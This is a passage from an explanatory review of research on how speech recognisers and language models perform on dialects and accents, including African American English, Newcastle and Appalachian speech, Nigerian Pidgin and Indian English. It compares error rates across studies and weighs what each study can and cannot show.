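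Their data support a weaker conclusion. Only 13 of the 1,854 errors that Apple's recogniser made for African American speakers coincided with any of the three features the study gives counts for (the two vowel patterns and dropped final consonants). White speakers kept "cot" and "caught" distinct almost as often as African American speakers did (4.0 times per speaker, against 4.3), so the distinction alone cannot explain why Google's recogniser made five errors coinciding with it for African American speakers and one for white speakers. Everyone read the same phrase, so the test could not have detected an effect of grammar.

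The wrong words themselves are stronger evidence that errors depend on pronunciation. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) examined an open recogniser's transcripts of thirteen British men with non-standard accents. About 10 per cent of the content was wrong. Most errors were substitutions, and most of the substituted words sounded like what the man had said, though most changed the meaning. *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation* (O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen, 2023) found a similar regularity in second-language speech, where a recogniser's errors were consistent across speakers of similar varieties.

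A decoder's design affects what these errors look like. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025), a recogniser without a language model got 12,734 of the words under study wrong, and only 7.9 per cent of its errors were real words that closely resembled the spoken one. Such a recogniser spells out what the encoder detects, so it can write "tes" or "dat" where a decoder with a language model would usually write a real word.

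Two studies of regional accents show how a vowel shift can cause recognition errors. In *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), Lai, van Hell and Lipski asked people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania to read two passages aloud. The recogniser in DARLA, a tool for linguists, misidentified more sounds in the Tennessee readings. The researchers traced 50.2 per cent of the errors in those readings to the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of linked changes in which "time", for example, sounds like "tahm". DARLA struggles with other accents too. *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* gives DARLA's word error rate as 59.5 per cent for Southern speakers and 47.2 per cent for Midland speakers. Because DARLA uses statistical methods older than today's neural networks, the studies don't show how many errors the vowel shift causes in current products.

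Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, tested a current commercial product on unscripted speech from north-east England. They chose Rev AI because it did best of four systems on the recordings, but its average word error rate was still 32 per cent. They sorted by hand more than 3,000 errors from interviews with 83 speakers. Most came from pronunciation, notably local vowels and glottalisation (a catch in the throat in or instead of a "t"), while others came from local words and non-standard grammar. For the vowels they measured, the risk of an error depended on exactly how the speaker pronounced the vowel, so a simple label of "local" or "standard" would miss part of the effect. They counted only errors that they could attribute to dialect and left out those due to noise or overlapping speech, so pronunciation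 may cause a smaller share of all errors.

### Grammar

Martin and Tang (2020) tested whether Google's speech service and Mozilla's DeepSpeech make more errors on the habitual "be" of AAE, as in "Sue be singing", than on other uses of "be". According to *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), a review of research on bias in speech recognition, both systems made more errors on the habitual "be" and on the words around it, though Google's did better than Mozilla's. Since "be" sounds much the same in either use, the difference probably comes from the context.

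If a decoder uses the preceding words to predict the next one, an error on one word makes the following words harder to get right. Martin and Tang called this a domino effect. For example, a recogniser may write "became" for "be comin'", which loses the habitual meaning.

Mojarad and Tang compared a grammatical feature with a pronunciation feature in the same CORAAL interviews. The grammatical feature was the omission of "is" or "are", as in "she happy", which AAE allows only where mainstream US English could shorten the verb, as in "she's happy". The pronunciation feature was the dropping of a final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test". They used five recognisers: Whisper's smallest English model, two sizes of wav2vec 2.0 (a CTC system without a language model) and two versions of Kaldi, an older design with separate components for sound and language.

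When a speaker left out the verb, the word error rate was 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher, or roughly one more error for every ten words. A dropped consonant added at most 3.2 points, and for four of the five recognisers this effect disappeared when the researchers counted each utterance only once. The dropped consonant mainly affected its own word, whose odds of being transcribed correctly were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced the consonant. When both features occurred in one utterance, their effects added up, with no sign that either made the other worse.

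The effect of the dropped consonant may be larger than these figures suggest. Software decided whether each speaker had dropped it, and it agreed with one human annotator on 64 per cent of words and with another on 41 per cent. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 60 per cent. With labels this uncertain, each group in the comparison includes some words that belong in the other, which tends to make a real difference look smaller. The figure for missing verbs may be too high, because people may leave out the verb when they are speaking most casually and using more of the other features of AAE. The researchers labelled only the two features, so they could not separate the effects of the others.

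### Does sound matter more than grammar?

Studies in which all speakers say the same words show that differences in sound alone can cause a large gap, but they cannot measure the effect of grammar. In Koenecke and colleagues' interviews, the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers was about 6 points smaller for identical phrases than overall. Grammar and vocabulary may explain some of that difference, but the identical phrases were also short and common, which may have made them easier to recognise.

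Mojarad and Tang's results do not settle the question in favour of grammar either. Mojarad and Tang compared only one grammatical feature with one pronunciation feature, and the pronunciation feature was a consonant, whereas the Appalachian and Newcastle studies point to vowels. Dropped consonants are also more common in AAE than missing verbs, so they could cause more errors in total even if each one has a smaller effect.

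Pronunciation probably causes more of the total gap, since it affects nearly every word while grammar affects only some sentences. For speakers with a strong accent and standard grammar, such as many Scots, grammar can hardly contribute. For speakers of AAE, both matter, and a recogniser that learned only the accent would still make errors on sentences such as "she happy".

### Do pretrained language models widen the gap?

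Decoders tend to fill gaps in the sound with standard wording, so those that have already learned from large amounts of text might widen the disparity between accents. Ginjala and colleagues tested this with nine openly available recognisers: one without a language model, three versions of Whisper, whose decoder learned from transcripts, and five with a pretrained language model as the decoder.

The roughly 43,000 recordings came from two collections. About 16,400 were from Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences and can report their accent. The other 26,470 were from Fair-Speech, a Meta collection in which Americans of different ethnic groups read the same sentences. The table gives the error ratio, here the highest group's error rate divided by the lowest group's, and the word error rates for Indian and US accents. "Compression" is how much a recogniser condenses the sound before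 passing it to a pretrained language model.

| Recogniser | Decoder's language model | Compression | Ratio, ethnic groups | Ratio, accents | Indian accent, WER (%) | US accent, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | None | – | 1.6 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 16.4 |
| Whisper Small | Learned from transcripts | – | 4.0 | 3.2 | 17.6 | 11.5 |
| Whisper Medium | Learned from transcripts | – | 3.3 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 8.8 |
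| Whisper Large v3 | Learned from transcripts | – | 3.1 | 5.3 | 19.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | Pretrained | Low | 3.7 | 2.7 | 11.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Pretrained | Low | 3.0 | 1.8 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | Pretrained | Medium | 3.5 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Granite Speech 2B | Pretrained | High | 2.5 | 3.3 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Granite Speech 8B | Pretrained | High | 2.3 | 3.7 | 12.9 | 10.6 |

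Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine recognisers. The ratio of error rates between ethnic groups ranged from 2.3 to 3.7 for recognisers with pretrained decoders and from 3.1 to 4.0 for Whisper, so by this measure pretrained language models did not widen the gap. However, when only Black and white speakers are compared, Whisper Large v3 had the smallest difference. The ratio for wav2vec 2.0 was low, but its error rates were high, at 26 per cent for white speakers and 42 per cent for Black speakers.

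The test covers accent but not dialect grammar, because the participants read prepared sentences. A decoder that prefers standard English has an advantage when the sentence is standard. Testing whether it would change "she happy" to "she's happy" more often than Whisper does would require recordings of unscripted speech. Some of the pretrained models may also have been trained on the test sentences, because Common Voice takes them from Wikipedia. Ginjala and colleagues reply that memorised text would have helped all groups equally, yet the gap for Black speakers remained.

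### Whisper and Indian-accented speech

Larger Whisper models were not always more accurate on Indian accents. The word error rate fell from 17.6 per cent with the small model to 13.2 with the medium one, then rose to 19.0 with Large v3, mainly because Large v3 inserted more words that nobody had said. It added 9.62 words for every 100 spoken, compared with 3.22 for the small model and 1.53 for the medium one. For US accents, Large v3 added fewer than one per 100.

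Large v3 inserted 495 words into 511 recordings. Of these, 213 came from loops in which it repeated a phrase, and 236 were small grammatical words. The other 46 included invented content, such as "go and see what happens" in place of "grow sea monkeys". Pretrained decoders mostly made milder mistakes. For example, Canary-Qwen added "the" before "carnations" in "in korea carnations express admiration".

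Large v3 may not be worse than the small model on Indian accents. The margin of error for its error rate runs from 9 to 44 per cent, because many of the errors come from a few recordings in which it repeated words in long loops. Without the 213 repeated words, its error rate would have been about 15 per cent, lower than the small model's. It also replaced fewer words with wrong ones (8.3 per 100, against 12.9). Large v3 was therefore better at identifying Indian-accented words, but more likely to get stuck in a loop.

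### Audio compression

Among pretrained decoders of similar size, recognisers that compressed the audio more had a larger accent gap. Expressed as a ratio, the gap was 1.8 for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, 2.0 for Canary-Qwen and 3.3 for Granite Speech 2B. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that compression discards fine pronunciation details needed for unfamiliar accents. This is plausible, but the smaller Qwen model compresses little and had a ratio of 2.7, higher than Canary-Qwen's. The order also reversed for ethnic groups, where Granite Speech had the lowest ratios of the five recognisers.

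The ratio also makes Granite Speech 2B look worse than it was. Its error rate was 10.4 per cent for Indian accents and 3.1 per cent for Canadian ones, the lowest Canadian rate of any recogniser in the test. With Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's higher Canadian rate of 4.6 per cent, Granite's ratio would have been about 2.3. The Canadian group had 99 recordings and the African group 51, so a few difficult recordings could have changed the ranking.

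Comparing nine models cannot separate the effect of compression from the other differences between them. Both low-compression models come from Alibaba, the medium-compression one from Nvidia and both high-compression ones from IBM, and each company used its own training data. The results would look the same if Alibaba had trained on more recordings of Indian speakers. A direct test would be to train recognisers that differ only in compression on the same recordings.

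### Noise and silence

Ginjala and colleagues also altered the recordings by adding noise, adding echo, inserting silence or blanking out parts of the audio, each at three strengths. They tested nine recognisers on two datasets under each of the 12 resulting conditions, for a total of 216 runs.

Blanking out 30 per cent of the audio shrank the ratio between ethnic groups' error rates for every recogniser, but only because everyone's error rate was high. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's error rate on Fair-Speech, for example, rose from 4.7 to 33.9 per cent. Moderate noise widened the same model's accent gap. Its error rate rose from 7.8 to 11.3 per cent for Indian accents and fell slightly for Canadian ones, so the ratio between them rose from 1.8 to 3.0. A recogniser with fairly even error rates across accents in quiet conditions may therefore have a larger gap when there is noise.

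Adding silence to recordings changed which speakers Whisper's hallucinations affected. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to 75 per cent of each recording's length, Large v3's error rate for Indian accents fell from 19 to 15 per cent, while the rate for English accents from England rose from 8 to 30 per cent. Almost all of that rise came from words that Whisper added. This suggests that the loops on Indian-accented recordings come from a weakness in Whisper that different conditions can trigger for different speakers, rather than from the accent alone.

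### Where inside a model the gap appears

To find where the gap arises, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, attached a simple transcriber to each layer of eight encoders. Because the transcriber could learn little, differences between groups had to come mainly from the encoder. Second-language speakers were already at a disadvantage in the first layer, and the gap grew in later layers as recognition improved. Further training lowered error rates but hardly changed the gap, even with a method designed to make the encoder ignore differences between groups.

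One of the encoders, trained only on French audio, showed the same pattern, so a shortage of accented English in an encoder's training data cannot be the whole explanation. Either some speech is harder to represent regardless of the training data, or the second-language recordings in the test were harder for other reasons. The gap also grows across layers partly because the first layers are so poor for transcription that everyone's error rate is high, which leaves little room for a gap, as with the blanked-out audio.

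An encoder can preserve information that the final transcript loses. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied AAE speakers who dropped the last consonant of words ending in "nt" or "nd". They trained a small classifier to predict the dropped consonant from the encoder's representation of the remaining "n". At the best layer, it was right about 93.5 per cent of the time with wav2vec 2.0 and 95 per cent with Whisper Small, so the encoders had not treated the consonant as simply missing. However, the encoders process the whole utterance, so the classifier may have relied partly on the surrounding words rather than on traces of the consonant in the sound.

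Removing information about accent from a recogniser's encoder does not appear to reduce errors or narrow the gap between accents. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) tested a small wav2vec 2.0 model on 700 recordings in seven accents and found that a speaker's accent was easiest to identify from layers 2 to 4. When Parekh weakened the part of the representation that distinguished the accents, the average word error rate rose from 32.7 to 33.0 per cent, and the gap between the best and worst accents rose from 21.3 to 21.7 points. These changes are tiny and come from one model, but they fit the explanation that recognisers tell words apart using the same differences in vowels and consonants that reveal an accent.

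## Do language models answer less well when asked in a dialect?

On most tests, language models answer fewer typed questions correctly when the questions are in AAE than when they are in standard English, even though accent plays no part. For three leading models of 2024, the difference ranged from about 3 to 12 percentage points. It depended heavily on the type of question, and some of it may come from how researchers reworded the questions.

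### The same questions in two dialects

The most comprehensive test is ReDial (Reasoning with Dialect Queries), which Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. It contains 1,216 questions from seven existing benchmarks: 314 on coding, 362 on logic, 300 on maths and 240 on planning. A planning question lists the steps of a project, how long each takes and which steps must come before others, and asks for the shortest possible total time.

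The researchers hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite the questions in the way that sounded natural to them, without changing numbers, names or anything else that affected the answer. Speakers with a background in computer science rewrote the coding questions. Another AAE speaker checked each rewrite for naturalness, and people who did not speak AAE checked that it kept the essential information. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged each pair of original and rewritten questions three times, and the researchers inspected the pairs it rejected all three times. They sent faulty rewrites back to the AAE speakers for correction.

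This is one of the logic questions, without its instructions:

| | Standard version | AAE version |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | All bears in zoos are not wild. | All bears in zoos ain't considered wild. |
| Second premise | Some bears are in zoos. | There are some bears livin' in zoos. |
| Statement to judge | Not all bears are wild. | Not every bear out there be wild. |

The model has to say whether the statement is necessarily true, necessarily false or neither. In the standard version it is necessarily true. In the AAE version, a strict reader could answer "neither", because a bear that people don't consider wild might still be wild. This slight change in meaning has nothing to do with AAE grammar, and it passed all the checks.

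Lin and colleagues tested the models between September and December 2024. They marked every answer pass or fail, and code passed only if it worked on a full set of test cases. The gaps in this table come from unrounded figures.

| Model | All questions, standard (%) | All questions, AAE (%) | Gap (points) | Planning, standard (%) | Planning, AAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 | 78.3 | 31.2 |
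| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 | 4.3 | 76.2 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 | 87.9 | 71.7 |
| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | 94.2 | 92.5 |

The drop was statistically significant for every model except the smaller version of Llama 3, which failed more than half the questions in both dialects. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures describe chatbots as they were in 2024.

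### Where GPT-4o went wrong

GPT-4o answered about 141 fewer questions correctly in AAE than in standard English, and about 113 of those were planning questions. On the other 976 questions its pass rate fell by only 3 points, and in maths it hardly changed, from 93.3 per cent to 93.0 per cent.

Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its pass rate on the AAE planning questions from 31 to 66 per cent, but did not help with the standard versions. Perhaps GPT-4o already worked through the standard questions without being told to, but often went straight to an answer when the question was in AAE. If so, much of the gap came from how it responded to a casual style rather than from a failure to understand the dialect. This can't be confirmed from the pass rates alone.

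Some errors involved following instructions rather than reasoning. One AAE coding question began "you gon' write a python function, python_function", and GPT-4o treated this as a general remark instead of an instruction to give the function that name. Other errors may come from how the questions were rewritten in AAE. In a maths question about a bakery, the AAE version said that Saturday's apple pie sales were 4 boxes lower than Sunday's, and then that Sunday's sales included "15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o noticed a contradiction and got stuck. Lin and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the comparison, but the question as they quote it does contradict itself.

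Nobody has counted how often rewording a question in dialect changes its correct answer. Such cases matter most where the gap is small. About 23 of the roughly 32 questions that o1 lost in AAE were logic questions, the type in which a small change of wording is most likely to change the correct answer.

### What in the wording causes the errors?

Lin and colleagues first tested whether the models did worse on AAE simply because they were less familiar with it. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The AAE questions had about twice the perplexity of the standard ones (17.5 against 9.4 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1). They then added typing errors to the standard questions until these were as hard to predict as the AAE ones. The larger models still did worse on AAE, so unfamiliar text cannot be the whole explanation.

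Next, they used software to insert AAE grammar into the standard questions by rule, at several densities. Pass rates generally fell as the density rose. But even at the highest density, every model except Phi-3 Mini, the smallest of the five, lost less accuracy than it did on the questions that people had rewritten. Grammar therefore accounts for only part of the drop on the rewritten questions.

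To find out what else the AAE speakers had changed, the researchers looked for the items that best distinguished the two sets of questions. The top five were the apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". "Up" came from phrases such as "wrap it up", which one speaker used for "encode the answer", rather than from AAE grammar. GPT-4o did worse on questions with more of these items (a correlation of −0.32, compared with −0.26 for a list of 12 well-known AAE words and markers). Lin and colleagues concluded that AAE's conversational habits matter as well as its grammar.

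Both correlations are weak, and the experiment did not test the questions in casual mainstream US English. Many of its speakers would also say "wrap it up" in a casual message, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the drop comes from AAE and how much from informality. AAE speakers who write casually get worse answers in either case, but other people who write casually might too.

Another possible cause is the way models divide text into pieces. A common word such as "building" may be a single piece, while "buildin'" takes three. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) made nine small models read the ReDial questions letter by letter, so that neither dialect had an advantage. The accuracy gap widened for five models and narrowed for four, so the division into pieces does not seem to explain the gap. However, these models learned to read in pieces, so reading letter by letter is an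 unusual task for them.

### Exam questions and explanations

ReDial's questions have short, checkable answers. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) also examined models' explanations in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*. They gave seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo and small versions of Llama, 2,850 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects and 1,333 logic puzzles. A language model converted the questions into AAE, using instructions that covered 11 grammatical features.

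All seven models were less accurate in AAE. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85 to 71 per cent in social science, from 80 to 69 in the humanities and from 82 to 75 in science and maths. On the logic puzzles it fell only from 64 to 62 per cent. When the researchers asked 100 of the exam questions ten times each, GPT-4 Turbo also changed its answer more often for the AAE versions.

The models gave simpler explanations for AAE questions than for standard English ones. Zhou and colleagues scored the explanations with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which uses sentence and word length and gives easier texts higher scores. The average was 4.6 to 11.2 points higher for AAE, depending on the model. The explanations for AAE questions also contained more pronouns and positive words, and fewer words that express certainty.

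Zhou and colleagues think the simpler explanations are probably harmful, though some people would prefer them. Whether they are harmful depends on what the models left out, which a formula based on length cannot measure. Wrong answers help nobody, so the drop in accuracy is more clearly a problem.

The size of that drop is less certain because it depends on how well the questions were converted into AAE. Converting them back into standard English preserved the meaning in 93.7 per cent of cases, by the researchers' measure, so altered questions may explain several points of the gap. Language models also write AAE unreliably. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared text that three models wrote as AAE speakers with real interviews and tweets, and found that Llama 3 used the habitual "be" only 14 per cent as often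 as people did. But Zhou and colleagues gave their converter explicit rules and examples, which probably helped, and AAE speakers rated the realism of its sentences at about 8 out of 10.

A prompt that combined several strategies, such as telling the model to act as an expert teacher and to recognise the dialect, cut GPT-4 Turbo's gap on the exam questions from 10.7 to 4.8 points, mostly by improving the AAE answers.

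### Tests of newer models

Yang repeated the ReDial test in 2026 on GPT-5.5 and its smaller version, and on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models of various sizes. Every model family still did worse when asked in AAE. Yang used about 300 questions for each condition, reworded the instructions and removed faulty items, so the results cannot be compared directly with those from 2024 to tell whether the gap has shrunk.

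Small models appear to have larger gaps on some tasks. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, and on a version of it that rule-based software had converted into AAE. The models scored 10 to 12 points lower on the AAE version. People often choose models of this size because they can run them on their own computers.

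A model can also interpret the same message differently in the two dialects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) collected 17,479 tweets in AAE, had a language model translate them into standard English, and asked six open models whether each version was positive, negative or neutral. The most consistent model gave the two versions different labels in 15 per cent of pairs, and the least consistent did so in 53 per cent. The study does not establish which label was right, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error. A translation can also change the tone of a tweet, but Gemma 3 still labelled 13 per cent of pairs differently after the researchers excluded those most likely to have translation problems.

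### What a smaller gap in reasoning models shows

OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Its absolute gap on ReDial was less than a quarter of GPT-4o's, and its relative gap was also smaller. o1 failed 1.2 times as often in AAE as in standard English, compared with 1.7 times for GPT-4o.

This suggests that a model can recover from a poor first reading of a question if it can check that reading before answering. It doesn't show that reasoning alone closes the gap. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step narrowed the gap for GPT-4o but widened it for GPT-4, from 6.7 to 11.5 points, and for GPT-3.5, from 7.2 to 10.1. o1's training may also have differed from GPT-4o's in other ways that matter for dialect.

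The test may also have been too easy for o1. It passed about 94 per cent of the planning questions in standard English and 95 per cent of the maths questions, so it may have had enough spare ability to cope with unfamiliar wording. Harder questions could reveal a larger gap.

Lin and colleagues asked several models to restate each question in standard English before answering. Pass rates generally rose in both dialects, but the models wrote longer responses, which take more time and money. Their results on AAE questions were still worse than their results on standard questions without the extra step, so an AAE speaker who paid by the word would pay more for a less accurate answer than a standard English speaker who skipped the step.

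Reasoning can help a model recognise a dialect without making the model more likely to use it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) first asked models whether each of 100 excerpts from the CORAAL interviews contained any of five grammatical features, such as the habitual "be" or a missing "is". The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a feature or reports one that is not there. With the same instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.62 without reasoning and 0.84 with it. Without reasoning, it found nearly all the features, but about half of those it reported were not there.

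The models then had to write the next turn of each conversation. Gemini used at least one of the five features in 7.1 per cent of its turns without reasoning and 5.0 per cent with it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini did so in 7.5 per cent. Both models fell well below the human rate: in the interviews themselves, 14 of the 100 next turns contained at least one of the features.

De Timmerman and colleagues argue that models should adapt to a speaker without an explicit request, but AAE speakers may not want this from a chatbot. The researchers cite a study in which AAE speakers rated chatbots lower the more AAE features the chatbots used. One linguist did all the labelling, and the study covers only two families of small commercial models. Still, its finding that a model could recognise AAE well and write little of it is a reason to treat recognising and writing AAE as separate skills.

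### Other varieties of English

Most research on whether models answer dialect questions correctly has studied AAE. *Trans-EnV* (2025), the broadest attempt to cover more varieties, used a language model to convert six benchmarks into 38 varieties of English. Seven leading models of the time did significantly worse on the non-standard varieties. The benchmark questions have known answers, so this is evidence of lower accuracy, but the size of the effect depends on how closely the converted text resembles what people write.

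Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *DialectLLM*, give reasons to doubt the resemblance. They worked with native linguists to produce conversations in nine national varieties: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. Native speakers of six of these varieties compared the conversations with *Trans-EnV* versions and preferred the *DialectLLM* ones about 99 per cent of the time. In one Irish example, *Trans-EnV* produced "Thou have any tips", which Irish reviewers considered archaic, and kept the American "linen closet", where *DialectLLM* used the Irish term, "hot press".

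Unnatural text can make a model's difficulty with a dialect look larger or smaller than it is. An odd "thou" could confuse a model that would have no trouble with real Irish English, while a conversion that changes only grammar leaves out local vocabulary that might cause errors.

Oh and colleagues tested 17 models on two tasks, identifying the variety of English used in a conversation and choosing the reply that matched it. The best models answered correctly about 70 per cent of the time. They tended to mistake Canadian and Philippine English for American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British. None reached 40 per cent on Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it correctly 33 per cent of the time and called it American 31 per cent of the time.

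Neither task tests whether a model answers correctly. Oh and colleagues suggest that failing to identify a variety leads to other errors, such as when a British customer asks a shopping assistant for red pants, meaning underwear. But most questions have the same answer whether a Canadian or an American asks. The low score on Canadian English probably reflects its similarity to American English in writing more than how well the models serve Canadians.

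### Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian English

About 120 million people speak Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that developed from English and is usually considered a separate language. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) uses Pidgin to separate wrong answers that occur because a model doesn't understand the question from those that occur because it doesn't have the fact. Native speakers wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as a country's fertility rate. The researchers asked eight models each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English, Pidgin, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa.

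Asking questions about Nigeria in Pidgin instead of English made little difference to the models' accuracy. They averaged 20 per cent in English and 17.5 per cent in Pidgin. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 each fell from 28 to 26 per cent, a difference of two questions, and Grok 4.6 fell from 29 to 23. The country the questions were about mattered much more. In English, the models averaged about 50 per cent on questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, 30 points higher than on those about Nigeria.

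The small effect of Pidgin is partly due to how few answers the models had in any language. A model that cannot give Nigeria's fertility rate in English cannot do worse when asked in Pidgin. On the British and American questions, where the models had more of the facts, Pidgin lowered scores by roughly 5 points. The pattern was stronger for Yoruba, which lowered scores by 9 points on the Nigerian questions and by 22 to 24 on the others. For a Nigerian asking about Nigeria, better handling of Pidgin would help much less than better data about the country.

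Language may affect answers to medical questions more, because the model has to interpret a description as well as recall a fact. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) wrote 20 short patient cases in standard English, Pidgin and Yoruba-influenced English. Two small models had to choose between COVID-19, another pneumonia and no illness. Llama 3.1 got 80 per cent right in standard English, 65 in Pidgin and 60 in Yoruba-influenced English. N-ATLaS, a model adapted to Nigerian languages, got 85 per cent right in standard English, 55 in Pidgin and 75 in Yoruba-influenced English.

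With 20 cases, each counts for 5 points, so Llama's loss in Pidgin is three patients and N-ATLaS's is six. The drop for N-ATLaS is large enough to warrant a bigger test, especially since its developers built it for Nigerian users. The evidence on Nigerian English is even thinner. These 20 cases in Yoruba-influenced English are the closest these tests come to measuring whether models answer correctly in the English many Nigerians write, and Yoruba speakers are only one of the country's large language groups.

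## How well do speech and language systems handle Indian English?

In the best recent comparison, speech recognisers made about twice as many errors on Indian English as on mainstream US English. Language models also understand Indian English less well than American, British or Australian English on most tests. The gap varies by task, and some of it comes from the software's lack of information about India rather than from the language.

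### Who speaks Indian English

About 130 million people in India, roughly a tenth of the population, speak English, according to *Svarah* (Javed, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), a test of speech recognition on Indian accents. English is the language of the Supreme Court and of most university teaching. Most of its speakers also speak at least one of India's other languages, of which the constitution recognises 22.

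The other languages Indians speak shape how they pronounce English. Speakers of Tamil and Malayalam, which are Dravidian languages of southern India, have different intonation from speakers of Hindi or Gujarati, which are Indo-Aryan. A person's accent can also change. The author Kalpana Mohan's English had strong Tamil and Malayalam influences until she moved to Tanzania and lost her regional accent, according to the magazine India Currents. A single error rate for "Indian English" therefore depends on whom the researchers recorded.

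Researchers differ on whether to call speakers of Indian English "non-native". Javed and colleagues use the term for everyone they recorded, because each was a native speaker of another Indian language. Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) call the Indian annotators of *BESSTIE*, a test of how well models recognise sentiment and sarcasm, native speakers of Indian English. Both descriptions can be true, since a person can learn English after Hindi and still be a fully competent speaker of Indian English. Some Indians grow up speaking English at home, so "non-native" is wrong for them on either definition.

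People object to the label "non-native" because it suggests a learner whose English is incomplete. In Mother Jones' *Hey Siri—Why Don’t You Understand More People Like Me?*, a writer who speaks fluent English and four Indian languages complains that people treat a British accent, but not an Indian one, as a mark of education. The label also affects how researchers explain errors. Those who consider "prepone" a learner's mistake would attribute a model's trouble with it to faulty English, while those who consider it an ordinary word of Indian English would attribute the trouble to a gap in the model's vocabulary.

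### Recognising Indian accents

Svarah contains 9.6 hours of English from 117 fluent speakers, who came from 65 districts and had 19 first languages. Most of it is unscripted talk about hobbies and other topics. The speakers also read sentences from Wikipedia and recorded everyday requests, such as ordering groceries or sending money. For comparison, Javed and colleagues used LibriSpeech audiobooks and recordings of native English speakers reading the Speech Accent Archive's short paragraph.

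| Recogniser | Svarah, WER (%) | Native speakers, same paragraph, WER (%) | LibriSpeech, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large | 7.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Nvidia Conformer | 14.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 24.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Google, US setting | 30.0 | 16.8 | – |
| Google, Indian setting | 20.7 | 63.7 | – |
| Microsoft Azure, US setting | 20.9 | 24.2 | – |
| Microsoft Azure, Indian setting | 21.3 | 30.1 | – |

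Whisper's error rate was 4.5 times as high on Svarah as on the paragraph read by native speakers, but Svarah includes unscripted talk, which is harder to transcribe than one short text. On the part of Svarah that people read aloud, which is a closer comparison, Whisper's error rate was 6.2 per cent, 2.3 times its rate on audiobooks. The low LibriSpeech figure for wav2vec 2.0 is a poor baseline because its developers trained it on other LibriSpeech recordings.

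The results for commercial systems are hard to interpret. Azure made more errors on native speakers reading a short paragraph than on Indians talking freely, and Javed and colleagues could not explain why. Google's Indian setting cut errors on Svarah by about a third but performed very badly on the native speakers, so the choice of setting can evidently matter a lot. Azure's Indian setting, however, did not help Indian speakers.

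Whisper's error rate also varied with the speaker's first language. It was 4.5 per cent for speakers of Maithili, 5.3 for Hindi and Tamil, 8.1 for Malayalam, 10.1 for Assamese and 11.6 for Bodo, which is spoken mainly in Assam. Tamil and Malayalam are closely related but had different error rates, so language family alone does not predict the error rate. But with an average of six speakers per language, one or two unusual voices could change the order.

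Javed and colleagues point out that recognisers did worst on the English of people who speak Assamese, Bodo and Nepali, languages for which developers have little data. But people whose first language has little data are not always harder to recognise in English. In *Voice of India* (2026), a test of recognisers on 15 Indian languages, the most accurate system had an error rate of 24.8 per cent on Maithili, well above its rate on most of the others. Yet the error rate in English was lowest for Maithili speakers.

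Nationality may matter as well as first language. The Nepali speakers in Svarah came from India, and Whisper's error rate for them was 9.8 per cent. The 57 speakers in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* came from Nepal, and open-source recognisers did substantially worse on their English than on LibriSpeech. The two tests used different recordings, so the results can't be used to tell which group is harder to recognise, but results for one group may not apply to the other.

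Whisper's error rate on Svarah was highest for everyday requests, at 11.2 per cent, compared with 7.4 for unscripted talk. These requests contained the names of Indian banks, brands and foods, and long account numbers. A recogniser with few examples of "Paytm", an Indian payment service, in its training data might misspell it whatever the speaker's accent. Some of these errors therefore come from unfamiliarity with Indian names rather than difficulty with Indian pronunciation.

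### Captions for Indian lectures

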